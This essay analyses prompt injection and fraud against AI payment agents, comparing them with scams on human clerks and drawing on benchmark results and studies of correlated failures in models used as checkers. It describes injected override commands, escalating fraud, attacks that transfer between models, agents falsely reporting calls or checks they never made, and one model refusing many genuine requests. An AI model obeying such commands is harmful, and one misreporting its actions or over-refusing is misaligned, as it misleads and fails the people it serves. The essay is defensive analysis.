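Schneier and Raghavan stress the differences between models and people in their IEEE Spectrum essay of 21 January 2026. They imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, and Schneier and Raghavan credit several layers of defence. Instinct makes people careful about actions they can't undo. Social learning teaches them whom to trust, because they remember who has helped or cheated them. Institutions add training, approvals and a manager to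 ask. People also have an "interruption reflex", which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels wrong. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all of that context to text, and that their training favours giving an answer over admitting doubt.

These defences can fail. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer used long phone calls to persuade fast-food managers to strip-search employees. The managers presumably had ordinary instincts, but the caller had time to make obedience seem appropriate.

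Schneier and Raghavan call current models "far more gullible than people". That is plausible, but hard to confirm from published failure rates. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that about 9% to 20% of people fall for simulated phishing, while email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. But the 97% comes from system prompts that the researchers had optimised to make the agents fail, so the comparison is between a worst case for agents and an average for people.

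### Is prompt injection just another scam?

OpenAI had already compared prompt injection to scams in its December 2025 post about the Atlas browser. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called that comparison misleading. It argued that scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits the architecture of language models. People can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models, so the comparison may shift responsibility to users.

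The March essay largely answers the point about responsibility, because it says developers should add the controls. The Decoder also overrates how much training helps people, since training made little difference in the hospital phishing experiment. But The Decoder is right that the causes differ between models and people, and the difference appears in tests.

He, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, designed 320 tasks with help from anti-fraud specialists. In each one, a fraudster sends messages to an AI agent that can move its user's money and open the user's password manager. GPT-5.4 played the fraudster. The researchers then repeated the tasks with blunt commands added to the messages, such as an order to ignore safety rules and make the transfer. Most people would take such a command as a sign of fraud. The table gives the attacker's success rate on the 160 Chinese-language tasks:

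| Agent's model | Deception alone | Deception with injected commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with a safety prompt | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% |

Opus 4.6 resisted the fraud more often when it included injected commands, as one would expect of a person. The same commands made the fraud more successful against GPT-6 and GPT-5.4. Resisting deception and resisting injected commands therefore seem to be separate abilities, and the comparison with an employee covers only the first. A company that tested GPT-5.4 with the safety prompt only against scams without injected commands would have thought it almost immune.

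### What an attacker gains when a model has the job

Suppose a company replaces ten clerks with ten copies of one assistant. If a fraudulent email deceives one clerk, several others may still see through it. Even the most effective email in the hospital experiment deceived fewer than a third of its recipients. But an injection that has worked once on a Claude or GPT model works again at least half the time, so it would probably deceive five or more of the ten copies. Changing who approves which payments makes collusion harder among staff, but it achieves nothing if every approver is the same model.

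An attacker can also practice in private on the same model the application uses. Someone trying to deceive a clerk, by contrast, risks being reported to the manager with each attempt, and a story that fooled someone at another company may not fool this clerk.

Models also act faster than people can review their actions. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article on whether the rules for human agents suit artificial ones, argues that monitoring becomes costly at superhuman speed and scale. It also cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the difficulty of having people monitor systems designed to outperform them. A clerk who misunderstands a rule might make a dozen wrong payments before a colleague notices, and an assistant could make hundreds in the same time. The company can slow the assistant down, though, with software that automatically holds every payment for a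 day or caps the number per hour.

Employers also influence staff through pay, dismissal and reputation. *Governing AI Agents* points out that models don't value money or freedom by default, so these incentives don't affect them. Programming a model to value its own resources would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent. This difference matters less for prompt injection than for embezzlement, because a deceived clerk is already trying to do the job properly. But fear of blame gives a busy clerk a reason to call the supplier before paying. With a model, software has to refuse the payment until someone has made the call. Penalties can still influence the companies that build and deploy agents, and the article makes liability one of its three principles for governing agents.

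A clerk who has received two odd requests from a supplier will probably examine the third more carefully, but an assistant often starts each task with no record of earlier ones. Memory alone may not be enough, because *SEA* found a similar weakness within single conversations. Fraudsters began with a small request, such as a ¥50 registration fee, and worked up to ¥3,000 or more, while the agents judged each request separately. Ordinary software can add up what an agent has sent to each recipient and block further payments once the total reaches a limit.

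### What a company can do with a model but not with a clerk

Companies can control models in ways they can't control staff. A company can keep emails away from the model that requests actions, as in the two-model designs described earlier. It can also delete a conversation that has gone wrong and start again, whereas an employer can't make a clerk forget an email. OpenAI's question about what controls a human should have is therefore a good starting point, but it leaves out some of the best options.

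Models are also much easier to test than people. The hospital sent each employee one fake email a month, while contestants in the public competition on indirect injection attacked models hundreds of thousands of times, with no real money or data at risk. Staff would notice that many tests, and what they learned from the early ones would distort the results of later ones.

When a developer finds a new kind of attack, it can retrain the model and update every copy, though an update that makes the model worse also reaches every copy. He, Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, on frauds that another model devised. The attacker's success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, close to the 35.0% for the much larger Opus 4.6. In a separate test, the trained model completed 87.5% of genuine requests and wrongly refused 5%, so it had not simply learned to refuse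 everything. But longer training didn't always help. On a smaller set of tasks, the attacker's success rate was 40% after five rounds and 45% after seven.

### Will more capable models outgrow the problem?

Schneier and Raghavan are less confident than OpenAI. They don't know whether more sophisticated models will get better at moving between contexts, and they mention Yann LeCun's view that progress will require physical embodiment and "world models".

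The evidence on whether more capable models are more robust is mixed. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the more capable Claude models were more robust, with attempts succeeding 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Across models from different developers, however, the link between capability and robustness was weak.

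In *SEA*, GPT-6 was hardly better than GPT-5.4 at resisting deception alone, but much better when the fraudster added commands. GPT-5.4 resisted the fraud well in Chinese but not in English, where the fraud worked 43.1% of the time. Some of GPT-5.4's resistance came from refusing too much, since it also turned down 45% of genuine requests, more than an employer would accept from a clerk.

Intelligence also can't supply missing information, so even the best possible model has to check some claims with someone else. On average, the 11 models in *SEA* verified about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and none verified as many as a third. Attacks succeeded much more often in the tasks where the agent had no way to check. In the hardest tasks, accomplices answered the agent's enquiries and confirmed the attacker's story, which sometimes made the agent more willing to pay. People can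 be fooled the same way. A more intelligent model might decide to call the supplier every time, but payment software can require the call today, whichever model the company uses.

If better models don't solve the problem, designers have to give something up. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that an agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. For the drive-through they would choose fast and secure, with an agent trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. This is a rule of thumb, and a company can apply it to each action separately. The accounts department can pay verified accounts immediately but hold the 20 or so monthly changes of bank details until someone confirms them by phone.

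### Programs that fail together

Companies often use a second model to check the first. This works less well if both fail on the same inputs, a problem that software engineers studied long before language models. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

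Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program passed 200 random tests before the researchers ran a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. At those failure rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

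The students had made some of the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought this happened because some parts of the problem were harder than others, and they did not blame the specification. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded to them. The original conclusion was only that the assumption of independence had failed for this one problem, and that the method might still be useful if engineers allowed for shared errors.

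In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of the agents' programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs by different companies' agents, in different programming languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had used the wrong method to find the smallest circle around three points.

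Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting unusually bad programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. That weakness is tolerable when inputs are random, but an attacker would look for inputs that trigger shared mistakes.

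Using different models reduces the overlap in their failures but doesn't eliminate it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

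Language models also make similar mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. As models become more reliable, a second model may therefore become less useful for checking the first.

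When models make similar errors, they also judge each other less accurately, because a judge that makes the same mistake will mark a wrong answer as right. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, a Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model was better, scoring 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test while the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

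### Using one model to check another

These studies used ordinary problems, so they don't directly show what happens under attack, but the competition data give a rough idea. If an attack had to fool both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their failures were independent, it would succeed about 0.04% of the time (0.5% × 8.5%). But attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. On that basis, an attack would fool both models 0.2% to 0.4% of the time. That is five to ten times as often as independence predicts, and not much below the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 alone.

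This estimate rests on only 44 attacks, and both models had the same job in the test. A checker normally has a different prompt, so the attacker needs a text that makes one model request the payment and the other approve it. Such a text is harder to write, but the attacker can test drafts against both models beforehand.

A checker also adds more protection when it is more robust than the assistant it checks. Attacks developed on weak models rarely worked on robust ones, so a robust checker should stop most attacks tuned to a weaker assistant. A small, weak checker adds much less to a robust assistant, because an attack good enough to fool the assistant will often fool the checker too. Many companies still choose a small model as the checker to save money.

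Two layers that each miss one attack in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if their failures are independent. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a vendor would have to test the two layers together on about three million attacks and have none get through. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates. *Governing AI Agents* adds that AI monitors have the same weaknesses as other agents, and that their failures could do more damage if having them makes people trust the system more.

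As with human approvers, a second check is more useful if it uses different evidence from the first. A stranger who sends an email has far less opportunity to influence a checker that sees the proposed payment and the company's own records but not the email.

### Which controls carry over

| Control in a human office | With a model in the clerk's job |
|---|---|
| Narrow permissions, payment limits, a list of verified accounts | Works unchanged if software enforces it |
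| Calling the supplier | Works if the payment software requires the call and the model can't report the result |
| Audit log, comparison with the supplier's statement | Works if the model can't write or edit the records |
| Second approval, majority vote | Needs a checker with separate evidence, and preferably a person or a different model |
| Rotating the approvers | Fails among copies of one model |
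| Pay, discipline, reputation | Has no direct effect on the model |
| A feeling that something is wrong | Too unreliable to depend on |

The conditions on calls and records matter because models sometimes report actions they haven't taken. In *SEA*, Opus 4.6 did this 195 times in the 160 Chinese tasks. One agent told the fraudster it had already called the police, but it had not used any tool. Safety instructions reduced the fraudster's success rate against another model, GLM-5, from 61.8% to 36.9% but raised the number of false reports from 187 to 221. An assistant's claim that it has confirmed an account with the supplier is therefore not evidence that anyone made the call.

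A company can partly replace human suspicion with fixed triggers. Software can stop a payment and notify a person when the account is new, the amount is unusual or an email asks for secrecy. These triggers cover only the warning signs that somebody thought of in advance. A company that automates the whole process loses the clerk who knows the supplier and might notice that an email doesn't sound like the person who usually writes.
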